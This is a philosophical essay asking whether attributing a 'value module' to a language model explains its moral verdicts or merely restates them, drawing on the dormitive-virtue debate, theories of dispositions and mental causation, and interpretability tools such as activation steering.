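# Does a Value Module Explain an AI System's Moral Judgements or Only Restate Them?

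## The question and the ideas it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give moral judgements when asked. Suppose a user describes two cases to a model. In the first, a woman breaks a promise to visit a sick friend because she wants to watch a film, and the model answers that this is wrong. In the second, she breaks the same promise in order to rescue a drowning child, and the model answers that this is permissible. Each answer is a *verdict*, a single moral judgement that the system gives about a case.

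Someone who asks why the model gave these two verdicts might be told that it has a *value module*, a component that produces its judgements of right and wrong. Whether this explains the verdicts depends on what the speaker means by the phrase and what exactly they want to explain. If "value module" means only "whatever makes the model give verdicts like these", the reply adds nothing to what the questioner already knew. "The lights went out because a fuse blew" has the same form, but it refers to a part that an electrician can find and replace.

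Cases like these have a long history. In a passage quoted in the course slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties*, the philosopher W. D. Ross thought he would be justified in breaking a trivial engagement with a friend to prevent a serious accident. More recently, *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) tested language models on a set of cases from moral psychology about when a person may break a familiar rule. The pair is useful because the promise, the friend and the breach stay the same and only the purpose differs, so an account of the verdicts has to explain how the purpose changed them.

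### What "value module" can mean

The phrase can be a **label** for a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. On this use, a model "has a value module" if it tends to give verdicts of this sort when asked about a case. Psychology faced the same ambiguity long ago with the word "faculty". Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, distinguishes the faculty of judgement as the capacity to judge from the faculty as the set of underlying structures that give people that capacity. The label corresponds to the capacity. It helps with prediction, since someone who knows the tendency can guess that the model will also condemn breaking the promise for the sake of a nap. But citing the label as a cause of the tendency gives only a dormitive-virtue explanation, which accounts for an effect by naming a power to produce it.

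"Value module" can also mean a **designed part**. Engineers might write a program in which one piece of software proposes actions and another, stored in a file they can identify, rejects any that break a list of rules. The closest equivalent in today's chatbot development is probably the reward model, a separate network that developers train to score answers and whose scores they then use to train another model. But developers normally use the reward model only during training. It does not need to be running when the finished chatbot answers the question about the drowning child, so its use in training does not show that the chatbot contains a value module.

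The phrase can also mean a **found part**, a by-product of training that nobody designed and that an investigator later locates inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as grown rather than built. An automatic procedure adjusts the network to large quantities of data, and researchers then have to investigate the result. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for a value module of this kind in 14 models whose internal numbers are public. They asked whether a model has separate machinery for moral judgement or judges a theft with the same machinery it uses for a rude remark or a risky shortcut.

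Designed and found parts both count as structures in Samuels's second sense, but their names have different bases. A designed part is named for its purpose in the engineers' plan, even if it fails to serve that purpose. An investigator calls a found part "moral" after noticing that it was active in certain cases, or that tampering with it changed certain answers, so the name is a hypothesis about what the part does and could be wrong.

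### What there is to explain

The question "Why did the model call it wrong to skip the visit for the film?" is about one verdict. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the insides of neural networks, call an answer to this kind of question a local explanation (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). It identifies the input words or network components responsible for one particular output.

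A different question is what explains **the whole pattern** of verdicts: why the model condemns breaking a promise for amusement, allows breaking one to rescue someone, and draws the line in roughly the same place in new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this is the proper target of explanation. They want to explain how a network generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to deal with new inputs.

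Different computations can produce the same pattern of judgements. Two models might agree on every promise case in a test, although one computes something like the harm that would follow if the woman kept her promise, and the other has learned that "rescue" tends to go with approval and "film" with triviality. An explanation in terms of harm would predict the outputs of both models but be true only of the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match those inside the network.

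Work on the moral abilities of language models faces the same difficulty, which Haas and colleagues raised as the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the problem as how to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) accordingly distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the ability to produce them for the right reasons. Citing competence does not necessarily explain performance, although people often explain human performance this way, because "competence" can be a bare label, just as "value module" can.

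Finally, there is **the origin** of the pattern, or how the system came to have it. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) partly answer this by comparing models before and after the later stages of training. They report that an organised set of moral concepts already emerges in pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, and that later training rewires some of it. Even if this is entirely right, it does not identify the computation that led to "wrong" in the film case. A complete trace of that computation would still not explain why training produced a network that computes in this way.

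Keeping the questions apart also makes it clearer how much a label can explain. A listener who hears "It called this wrong because it generally condemns breaking promises for trivial reasons" learns that the verdict was not a fluke. But repeating that the model has this general habit doesn't explain why it has it.

### Loose and strict modules

The word "module" is also ambiguous. Loosely, a module is any part someone can distinguish from the rest, usually by what it does. Cognitive scientists often use the word in nearly this way, for components that are, as Samuels puts it, in some suitable sense distinct and specialised. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, treat functional specialisation as the central reason for talking about modules.

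The strict sense comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1983 listed nine marks of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives them as:

- domain specificity
- mandatory operation
- limited access from the rest of the mind
- speed
- informational encapsulation
- "shallow" outputs
- fixed neural architecture
- characteristic patterns of breakdown
- a characteristic course of development

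To count as a module, a system needs most of these features to an appreciable degree, and some matter more than others. Domain specificity means that the module handles only a narrow range of subject matter, such as faces. Encapsulation, which Fodor regarded as more or less essential, means that while the module is working it can use only its inputs and its own stored information, not information held elsewhere in the system. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently pointing arrowheads look unequal. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the measurement does not reach the module that estimates length.

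A moral module of this strict kind would be odd. Suppose the user writes only that a toddler has fallen into a canal. To reach "permissible", the module would need to store the facts about toddlers and deep water itself or receive them as input. Fodor himself denied that the systems behind belief and practical reasoning are modules, arguing that almost anything a person knows may turn out to bear on what to believe. Philosophers who wanted modules throughout the mind, including in reasoning, have had to weaken the notion of a module. Peter Carruthers, the most thorough of them, gave up encapsulation in Fodor's sense.

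A component found in a language model could therefore be a module in the loose sense but not the strict one, because it could lack either domain specificity or encapsulation. The components that Liga and colleagues located already provide some evidence on domain specificity, since they contribute about as much to judgements of prudence, manners, taste and evidence as to moral ones. If those components are a module, it may still be fair to call them a "value module", but not a "moral module". Whether they could be encapsulated depends on how a language model works.

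### From text to an answer

*Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), a University of Edinburgh explainer, defines a language model as a program that takes some text and assigns probabilities to possible next words. To get from the film case to the word "wrong", the program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "film" can come to reflect that somebody broke a promise. A second component, the feed-forward block, then processes the vector at each position separately.

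Both components add their results to what was there before. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step, in slightly different symbols, as

new h = old h + (attention output) + (feed-forward output),

where h is the vector at one token. Real models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the step. If h is (1, 2), attention adds (0.5, 0) and the feed-forward block adds (0, −1), then h leaves the layer as (1.5, 1). The numbers that the network computes in this way while it processes an input are its *activations*.

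After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last token to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If "wrong" had a score of 2, "permissible" had a score of 0 and there were no other words, "wrong" would get e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. The program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. In a long answer, the verdict may come only after hundreds of rounds, and by then the model's input includes everything it has already written.

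This addition makes it easier to look for a particular part inside a model. Ferrando and colleagues show that, leaving aside a rescaling step, a word's final score is a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token. A researcher can therefore ask how much each component contributed directly to the score for "wrong". A component can also affect the score indirectly, through what later components do with its output.

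Nothing in a language model's design encapsulates a component, or closes it off from what earlier components have written. Every component reads from and writes to the residual stream, the vector that accumulates from layer to layer, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) calls a "shared communication channel". Training might still produce an attention head that ignores nearly everything in the stream. But a person who claims to have found a module in a language model has probably found one in the loose sense, and would need separate evidence that it is a module in the strict sense.

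### Reading activations and changing them

A researcher may find a *direction* rather than a component such as an attention head. A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and position along it may represent how strongly a concept is present. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used way to get one. The researcher averages the activations over prompts that express the concept, averages them over prompts that do not, and subtracts the second average from the first.

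Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the average over cases of wrongdoing is (3, 5) and the average over innocent cases is (0, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The direction depends on who decided which cases count as wrongdoing. If the researcher sorted them by the model's own verdicts, those verdicts are built into the direction.

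The score of an activation h on the direction v is the dot product v·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the film case gives h = (2, 5), its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. If the rescue case gives h = (1, 0), its score is 0.6. Yu and colleagues use this score to measure how strongly a text lines up with a moral concept inside a model.

Two other tools for reading activations come up often. A *linear probe* is a simple model trained to predict a label or score from activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large set of vectors, called *features*, so that a weighted sum of just a few of them comes close to any given activation.

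A direction can also serve for control, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out: the researcher adds it to the activations or subtracts it from them. This is *steering*, and the formula is

h' = h + a·v,

where the number a sets how hard to push and which way. Take the film case again, with h = (2, 5), and let a = −4. Then h' = (2 − 2.4, 5 − 3.2) = (−0.4, 1.8), and the score on v falls from 5.2 to 1.2.

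Adding a·v always changes the score by a when v has length 1, so the fall of exactly 4 follows from the arithmetic. We have to run the model to find out whether its answer moves from "wrong" to "permissible", and whether the same change makes it approve of murder or stops it from writing a sensible sentence.

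## Why naming a faculty can fail to explain

The phrase "dormitive virtue" comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*. In one scene, performers act out a medical student's qualifying examination in mock Latin, and the examiners ask why opium makes people sleep. The student replies that it contains a dormitive virtue "whose nature it is to make the senses drowsy", and the doctors applaud and admit him to the profession. Taylor adds in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* that the student is the hypochondriac of the play's title.

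Molière was mocking scholastic medicine, which explained what a thing does by the virtues, powers or faculties in it. Taylor quotes several philosophers of the period who also complained about this kind of explanation. Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns by its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke thought that "faculty", "ability" and "power" were different names for the same thing. He wrote that talk of faculties amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting, and something able to understand does the understanding. That is undeniably true, but it doesn't explain how digestion works.

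Nicolas Malebranche was more bothered by how easily faculties multiplied. Philosophers saw that fire heats things and concluded that something in the fire, distinct from its matter, must do the heating. But fire also dries things, hardens some and softens others, so they gave it a faculty for each effect. Similarly, if a language model condemns cruelty, lying and theft, one could say it has a module for each. One could then add a module for every new test question without looking inside the model.

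Two centuries after Molière, Friedrich Nietzsche made the same joke about Immanuel Kant. Kant had asked how synthetic judgements a priori are possible. These tell us something about the world, such as that every event has a cause, but we do not learn them from experience. In section 11 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche summarises Kant's long answer as "By means of a means (faculty)". He asks whether that is an explanation or "merely a repetition of the question", then quotes Molière's doctor.

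In the same passage, Nietzsche writes that people were beside themselves over Kant's new faculty of knowledge, and that the jubilation peaked when Kant "further discovered a moral faculty in man". He says young theologians at Tübingen then went looking for more faculties, at a time when people could not yet distinguish finding from inventing. He gives no separate argument against the moral faculty here, and he is hardly fair to Kant, who had a detailed theory of how the mind's basic concepts make such judgements possible. Psychologists have since proposed a human moral faculty too, but as a scientific hypothesis that evidence can count against. Someone looking for a value module in a neural network could still easily confuse finding one with inventing one.

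Nietzsche wanted to replace Kant's question with the question of why creatures like us need to believe such judgements, whether or not they are true. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is probably why training produced a system that condemns cruelty. This is again a question about origins, and answering it would not explain what happens in the model when it reads about a cruel act.

### Four complaints about the doctor's answer

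Most philosophers agree that the doctor's answer is bad, but they disagree about why. Taylor distinguishes four complaints, each of which can be tried on the same statement about AI: "The model reliably condemns cruelty because it has a component that condemns cruelty." This has the form Taylor finds in the doctor's answer, that a thing reliably does something because it has a virtue for doing it. The speaker has described the component only by its output, although the word "component" makes the statement sound like a report on the model's insides.

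Nothing explains itself, so an explanation must be a different fact from the one it explains. If having a dormitive virtue just *is* reliably putting people to sleep, then a doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue has stated the same fact twice. Glanvill and Locke seem to have had this objection in mind, and it comes naturally to empiricists who accept powers only as patterns in events.

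If "value module" is only a label for a system's tendency to make certain moral judgements, it cannot explain that tendency, whatever we discover about the model. This objection doesn't apply when the term refers to a part that was designed into the system or found in it, because a part of a system is different from the system's tendency to behave in some way.

The doctor could reply that the virtue is a real thing in the opium that causes the pattern. This removes the circularity but leaves the thing itself a mystery. Early modern critics called such powers "occult" because nobody could observe them or describe their nature, and the only evidence for them was the effects they were supposed to explain. In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman still listed dispositions with angels and devils among the things he would not accept without an explanation.

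Claims that a model developed a part during training are open to this complaint when nobody has located the part. Someone might give a model a thousand stories about cruelty, see it condemn nearly all of them, and infer that training must have produced a cruelty detector. That may be right, but the verdicts would look the same if the model judged cruelty with the kind of general machinery that Liga and colleagues reported. A designed part is much less mysterious because its engineers can inspect it directly.

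Either the virtue is just the pattern of sleeping, which makes the doctor's answer circular, or it is something more, and he knows nothing about it except that it produces the pattern. If he avoids this mystery by saying "all I mean is that opium puts people to sleep", his answer is circular again. The problem in both cases is that he knows only the effects.

This does not prove that every appeal to an inner part must fail. A chemist can detect morphine in a sample without watching anyone fall asleep, so citing morphine neither restates the pattern nor leaves the cause a mystery. The dilemma applies to explanations that identify the inner part only by its effects.

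Taylor groups several objections under the heading of missing or misplaced causes. Some philosophers think that a disposition causes nothing, because all the causing is done by its *categorical basis*, the underlying structure that makes the thing behave as it does, such as the molecular structure of a glass. Michael Strevens objects more mildly that the doctor's answer is too abstract and lacks the causal detail an explanation needs. Jennifer McKitrick compares it with a better answer, that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides the body makes and therefore bind to opiate receptors in the brain. Her answer has parts and steps, and one could test it by blocking the receptors.

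Naming a faculty can fail to explain a judgement even when the faculty certainly exists. Suppose engineers write a filter for a chatbot and name the file "conscience". It is then true that the chatbot rejects cruel proposals because of its "conscience". But the filter works by matching proposals against a list of rules, and the name describes neither the rules nor the matching procedure. Similarly, if a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations and calls it "cruelty", we still need to know what earlier components write to it and what later components do with it. And if a named part itself judges whether something is cruel, we have to explain how it does so.

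The last complaint, which some historians attribute to Isaac Newton, is that a dormitive virtue is too specific to be basic. Newton allowed a few powers to play a fundamental role in physics, but none as narrow as a power to put people to sleep. Taylor regards this complaint as the most peripheral of the four because it applies to the dormitive virtue in particular, not to every explanation of the same form.

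The possibility that a faculty is basic, with nothing further to explain it, matters least for AI. The basic operations of a neural network are additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, and condemning cruelty is not one of them. So a researcher who finds a part for condemning cruelty cannot treat it as the place where explanation stops, and few would try. Engineers can always explain the code of a part they designed, and a name that is only a label does not refer to a separate power that could be basic.

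### What the doctor got right

The doctor's answer is still slightly informative. As Taylor points out, it directs attention to the opium and away from other possible causes, such as the patients' exhaustion or a warm, dark room.

A chatbot's moral verdicts have even more possible sources. The company that runs it may have put a hidden instruction to condemn cruelty in front of every conversation. The user may have worded the question so that only one answer was possible, or a separate program may rewrite the answers before anyone reads them. Someone who claims that the verdicts come from inside the model is rejecting these explanations, and could be wrong.

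David Lewis's analysis of dispositions makes this part of the claim precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from a simpler analysis: a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C happened. The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample. Connect a dead electrical wire to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but it is dead, so it is not disposed to conduct. Lewis's repair, slightly simplified, is this:

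x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to do M.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. The dead wire has no intrinsic property that would make it conduct, so Lewis's analysis gives the right result.

A chatbot could behave like Martin's wire. An operator's software could detect that a question is about cruelty and load a different set of weights (the numbers fixed by training) before the model answers. The service as a whole would condemn cruelty, even though the model loaded before the question arrived might have no tendency to do so.

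Lewis's analysis has trouble with other cases. A fragile glass in thick packing would not break if struck, even though its structure would stay the same, and philosophers still disagree about how to treat this case. But the analysis does show how the doctor can be right about something without knowing any chemistry. On this reading, he is claiming that opium has *some* intrinsic property that would, together with swallowing it, cause sleep. He did not need to know that the property involves morphine, and his answer would be just as true of a completely different drug that causes sleep.

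Lewis thought that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history, and that this information can be more or less complete. Taylor cites his account as one that would accept "Laura fell asleep because she ingested opium, which has a dormitive virtue" as at least a partial explanation. That sentence is about one person on one occasion, whereas most of the argument has been about the general claim that opium *reliably* induces sleep because of its dormitive virtue, which is much harder to defend. Similarly, "it has a component that condemns cruelty" is a better answer to a question about one of an AI system's verdicts than to a question about the whole pattern.

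A claim about a faculty can also explain a contrast. In Taylor's example, Laura fell asleep more quickly than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah did not. This is reasonable, but much of the explanation comes from the fact that only Laura took opium, which we could establish by looking in the two glasses. Now suppose that one chatbot condemns a cruel story and another does not. If only the first chatbot's company installed a filter, the filter may well explain the contrast. But if our only reason to think that the first chatbot has a cruelty component is that it condemned the story, citing the component just describes the contrast again.

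Historians and physicists often cite dispositions in explanations, and this is widely accepted. In *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, Handfield mentions a historian who explains a country's strange choice of ally by its neighbour's belligerence, and a physicist who explains an inaccurate measurement by the tendency of metal to expand when heated. The tendency to expand accounts for the bad measurement, but the physicist would need something else to account for the expansion. Similarly, a model's habit of condemning cruelty could explain why a crime novelist found it useless as a co-writer, even if naming the habit only labels the model's judgements.

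### Does dormitivity itself cause sleep?

Suppose the doctor is right that opium has some property that causes sleep. Laura takes opium, and the morphine in it puts her to sleep. Does the opium's *dormitivity* also put her to sleep?

The philosopher Ned Block raised the general form of this problem in *Can the mind change the world?* (1990). It arises for functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is a state with certain typical causes and effects, whatever physical form it takes. Dormitivity is a simpler property of the same kind. Being dormitive means having some other property that causes sleep. Philosophers call such a property *second-order* because its definition refers to other properties.

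In *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?*, Beakley (2002) reconstructs Block's argument. When one event causes another, it does so because of some of its properties, and most of its other properties are irrelevant. If the physical properties already account for the effect, counting the second-order property as a further cause gives the effect more causes than it needs. Block finds this sort of overdetermination unacceptable. On this argument, opium's chemistry already accounts for Laura falling asleep, so its dormitivity is not a further cause.

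Block describes the irrelevant properties as "screened off". Beakley takes a precise definition of this from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. X screens off Y from Z when

P(Z given X and Y) = P(Z given X) ≠ P(Z given Y).

Opium gives an example. Suppose a dose of morphine puts people to sleep 90 per cent of the time, and dormitive substances as a group do so 70 per cent of the time. Every such dose of morphine is dormitive, so if we know that Laura took morphine and then learn that it was dormitive, the probability of sleep stays at 90 per cent. If we know only that she took something dormitive, the probability is 70 per cent. Morphine therefore screens off dormitivity. This result depends on the other drugs, because if every dormitive substance worked 90 per cent of the time, all three probabilities would be equal and morphine would not screen off dormitivity.

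Beakley thinks arguments like Block's are much weaker than they look, because the philosophers who make them never settle on an account of causation, and the standard accounts do not support them. That may be right about pain, but there is a more direct reason to doubt that dormitivity causes sleep. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, points out that someone's falling asleep does depend on having taken something soporific, since they would otherwise have stayed awake. This kind of dependence is usually a good sign of a cause. But we have already counted the property that makes the substance soporific, so adding "being soporific" to the list of causes counts it twice.

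Beebee supports this with the example of a pillowcase on a washing line. The pillowcase has a disposition to move exactly as it is now moving whenever it hangs in exactly this way in exactly this wind. We could invent a disposition like that for practically any cause and effect, and it would be absurd to count them all as causes. Richard Rupert, whom Beebee discusses, has a related worry. Causal generalisations should be contingent, meaning that they could have been false, but it is hard to see how "being a cause of sleep causes sleep" could be false.

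A value module could still cause verdicts, because Block and Beebee are talking about properties. A component of a model may well cause the word "wrong" to appear by adding certain numbers to the activations. The argument rules out the component's *being a condemner of cruelty* as a second cause, alongside the numbers and whatever the rest of the network does with them. The description may nevertheless be useful. Beebee holds that properties of this sort can be worth citing in explanations even if they are not causally relevant. Elliott Sober and Larry Shapiro think, conversely, that a disposition might cause its effects without explaining them. Taylor remarks that all parties to that debate agree that the doctor's general explanation fails.

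The argument also applies only to the effect named in the property's definition. Dormitivity can easily affect other things. For example, a pharmacist may lock a pill away because it is dormitive, without knowing or caring what is in it.

### Powers that do explain

Some metaphysicians accept explanations with the same form as the doctor's. Taylor's example is that no ten-ton sphere of gold or uranium exists. The absence of a gold sphere is an accident, since nobody has happened to make one. But uranium would start a chain reaction and explode long before it reached ten tons, and Alexander Bird explains the absence of a uranium sphere by uranium's disposition to do this. Bird is a *dispositional essentialist*, meaning he thinks that the fundamental properties of things are dispositions by nature and that these dispositions explain the laws of physics. On this view, some explanations end with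 a disposition.

Other philosophers appeal to *grounding*, the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds. For example, scarlet paint is red in virtue of being scarlet. Being red and being scarlet are closely related, so a philosopher who accepts this as an explanation cannot reject the doctor's answer merely because sleep and dormitivity are closely related. Most philosophers also think grounding is not causation, so it does not matter if dormitivity causes nothing.

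I don't think either view gives much support to the claim that a value module explains a model's moral judgements. A model's disposition to condemn cruelty is far from fundamental, since it depends on billions of weights, and Beebee argues that the double-counting problem still seems to arise for non-fundamental dispositions such as fragility. A believer in grounding could say that the model's pattern of verdicts holds in virtue of its disposition to give them. This might be true, but it would not help anyone understand how the model works.

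Taylor proposes that an explanation must meet two conditions. The thing explained must really depend on the thing cited, and the dependence must be of a kind that suits the context of the question. The doctor's answer meets the first condition only if the virtue is a power in opium that grounds or causes the pattern of sleep, rather than just the pattern itself, and that is a question for metaphysics. But the doctor was taking a medical examination, where people who ask "why?" normally want a mechanism they can use. His answer could therefore be a good one in a metaphysics seminar and still deserve ridicule in the examination.

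Taylor compares this with a scene in the television comedy *Police Squad*. Somebody has thrown a rock through a window, and a detective asks a forensic scientist where the rock came from. The scientist starts to explain how the Earth cooled and formed a crust.

One difficulty is that Taylor counts relations between concepts as a kind of dependence. If "dormitive virtue" can be analysed as "something that reliably induces sleep", the doctor's answer may meet the dependence condition through a definition alone. Many philosophers who otherwise share her approach would not count this as dependence. Someone who does has to rely almost entirely on context to rule out bad explanations, but Taylor observes that complete circularity looks like a defect in any context.

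It therefore seems best to require that claims about value modules identify a dependence between things in the world. How much more we need depends on the context. A parent choosing between two chatbots may learn enough from hearing that one of them has a separate filter for cruel material. A researcher who wants to predict how the model will treat a new kind of cruelty needs to know what the component responds to, and being told that it "condemns cruelty" doesn't help with that.

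If "the model has a value module" is more than a label, it means at least that the model has some intrinsic property that, together with a question about right and wrong, would cause it to give the kind of verdicts we observe. This is roughly Lewis's analysis. This minimal claim would be false of a chatbot whose verdicts depended entirely on its operator's instructions, but it is probably true of any model that keeps condemning cruelty when those instructions change.

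But the property could belong to a single attention head or to all the weights taken together, and in the second case it would be odd to call them a component. This minimal claim leaves open which part of the model matters and whether that part does anything besides moral judgement. It also does not explain why the model labels it "wrong" to break a promise in order to see a film but "permissible" to break the same promise in order to save a drowning child.

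## What a non-circular explanation must supply

The doctor in Molière's play could have improved his answer in several ways. He could have found the virtue in a sample of opium without putting anyone to sleep, or removed it to see whether his patients stayed awake. He could have explained step by step what it does in the body, predicted which other plants would make people sleepy, or told the examiners why one patient slept and another did not. Someone who claims that an AI system has a value module can try to improve the claim in the same ways, which gives five tests:

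- *Independent identification*: we can pick out the component without using the verdicts we want it to explain.
- *Difference-making*: changing the component, while holding the rest fixed, changes the verdicts in the way the explanation implies.
- *Decomposition*: we can break the component's work down into steps, none of which is itself a moral judgement.
- *New predictions*: we can work out from the account, in advance, what will happen in cases that nobody used to build it, and we could turn out to be wrong.
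- *Contrast*: we can learn from the account why the system gave this verdict rather than the opposite one.

Philosophers have discussed each of these demands, usually separately. The grouping is this reference's own.

### Two hypotheses about one module

Here are two hypotheses about the module behind the verdicts on the broken promise, "wrong" for the film and "permissible" for the rescue:

- **Hypothesis A:** the module outputs "wrong" whenever the system says "wrong".
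- **Hypothesis B:** the module computes harm minus benefit, and outputs "wrong" if the result is above 2.

We need numbers to use B. Suppose some people who have not seen the model's answers read both stories and rate the harm of breaking the promise as 4 each time. They rate the benefit as 0 for the film and 9 for the rescue. B then gives:

film: 4 − 0 = 4, which is above 2, so "wrong"

rescue: 4 − 9 = −5, which is not above 2, so "permissible"

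Both hypotheses fit both verdicts. If the film story is changed so that the friend has a house full of visitors and hardly notices that the woman is missing, the raters might lower the harm to 1. The score would then be 1 − 0 = 1, so B predicts "permissible". If the model still outputs "wrong", that is evidence against B. A fits either answer, because under A the module outputs whatever verdict the system gives.

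A fails the test of independent identification, which restates the complaint about circularity as a requirement. Taylor notes that even Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who thinks context largely determines what counts as a good explanation, does not allow the answer to a why-question to merely repeat the content of the question.

B does better than A only because the raters scored the cases without seeing the verdicts. Suppose a researcher sees that the model called the altered film case "wrong", decides that the model must have detected more harm than the raters did, and changes the rating from 1 back to 4. If the researcher does this every time a verdict doesn't fit, B will also fit every answer and be no better than A.

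Anyone who makes a claim about a component must also find it. Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt them. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can predict it from them. Second, the network must use this information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. If we copy activations from a harmful case into the network while it processes a harmless one, the network should become more likely to treat the harmless case as harmful. A researcher could check all three conditions for harm using accident reports and descriptions of storm damage, without asking the model for any moral verdicts.

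### Predictions that could fail

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) illustrates this with three explanations of the seasons, adapted from the physicist David Deutsch. One of them, "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it", is unfalsifiable because a year without seasons would not count against it, and Hypothesis A is also unfalsifiable.

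In the second explanation, the goddess Demeter makes the world cold once a year, when her daughter is away visiting Hades. This is falsifiable and also false, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at the same time, while Australia has summer when Athens has winter. But its details are easy to vary, since we could replace Demeter with another unhappy goddess and make the same predictions. The third explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, is hard to vary because changing the details would change what it predicts.

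We can compare A and B on *fruitfulness*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure by the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when it was proposed. Suppose B's defender allows for some noise and gives B's predicted answer a probability of 90 per cent in each new case. A gives no reason to expect either answer over the other, so its defender can only give each 50 per cent. If the model then answers ten new cases as B predicts, and we treat the cases as independent, B gave those answers a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A gave them 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so B did more than 350 times better. B deserves credit for this because it could have done badly. If it had got four of the ten wrong, its figure would have been 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.00005, and A would have done about 18 times better.

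B is also easier to vary than it looks. The original two cases scored 4 and −5, so any threshold from −5 up to just below 4 would have given the same verdicts. In that respect the number 2 is like Demeter's name. If the model says "permissible" in the altered film case, which scored 1, the threshold must be at least 1, and further cases that score between 1 and 4 would narrow it down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

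log(accuracy) − complexity,

meaning that no small edit would increase this quantity. Changing B's threshold from 2 to 3 would leave it roughly where it was until somebody tested a case in between.

A formula could predict every verdict without explaining any of them. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, gives the example of Balmer's formula, which specifies the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. Finding light at those wavelengths confirms the formula, but nobody thinks the formula explains why hydrogen emits it. Cummins argues that the same is true of psychological laws. In the McGurk effect, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to make. Saying that someone heard that consonant "because of the McGurk effect" just describes what happened in more general terms, which Cummins compares with the dormitive virtue.

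He also points out that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and that Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. B could likewise predict moral verdicts accurately even if nothing in the model subtracts benefit from harm.

### Changing the component

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention has to change X without changing Y by some other route. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of ice cream sales, which are higher on days with shark attacks but do not explain them. Closing the ice cream stalls would not prevent the attacks, because hot weather brings out both the customers and the swimmers.

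For B, the obvious intervention is to change the number that represents benefit inside the module. In the rescue case, we change this number from 9 to 0 and leave the text alone. B then predicts a score of 4 and the verdict "wrong", even though the text still describes a drowning child. Since the harm is 4, B also predicts that the verdict will be "wrong" when we set the benefit below 2 and "permissible" when we set it to 2 or more.

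Rewriting the story so that no child is drowning would be a much less informative experiment, because it would change the words, the emotional tone and perhaps the length of the text as well as the benefit. Any of these changes might affect the verdict without going through the module.

The test requires the verdicts to change *in the way the explanation implies* because damaging a component that the model needs for reading English would also change its moral verdicts, along with everything else it says. The experimenter must also *hold the rest fixed* because a network may have a second component that takes over when the first stops working. The verdicts could then stay the same even though the first component had been producing them.

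The idea of contrast comes from work on why-questions, which van Fraassen analysed as asking why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives. The right answer depends on those alternatives. "Why did the model say 'wrong'?" could mean "rather than 'permissible'", "rather than 'it depends'" or "rather than refusing to answer". A value module might explain why the model said "wrong" rather than "permissible" but have nothing to do with why it answered rather than refused, which may depend on how the company trained it to handle sensitive topics.

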